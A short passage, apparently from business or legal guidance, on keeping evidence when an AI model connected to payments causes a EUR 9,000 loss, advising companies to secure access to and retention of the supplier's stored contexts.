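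The company has the invoice and the approvals, the bank has the payment order, and the AI supplier may have the only copy of the context. Without that copy, the company can prove that it lost EUR 9,000 but may be unable to prove why. It should negotiate access to the supplier's stored contexts before it connects the assistant to payments, and make sure the supplier keeps them long enough to investigate complaints that arrive months later.
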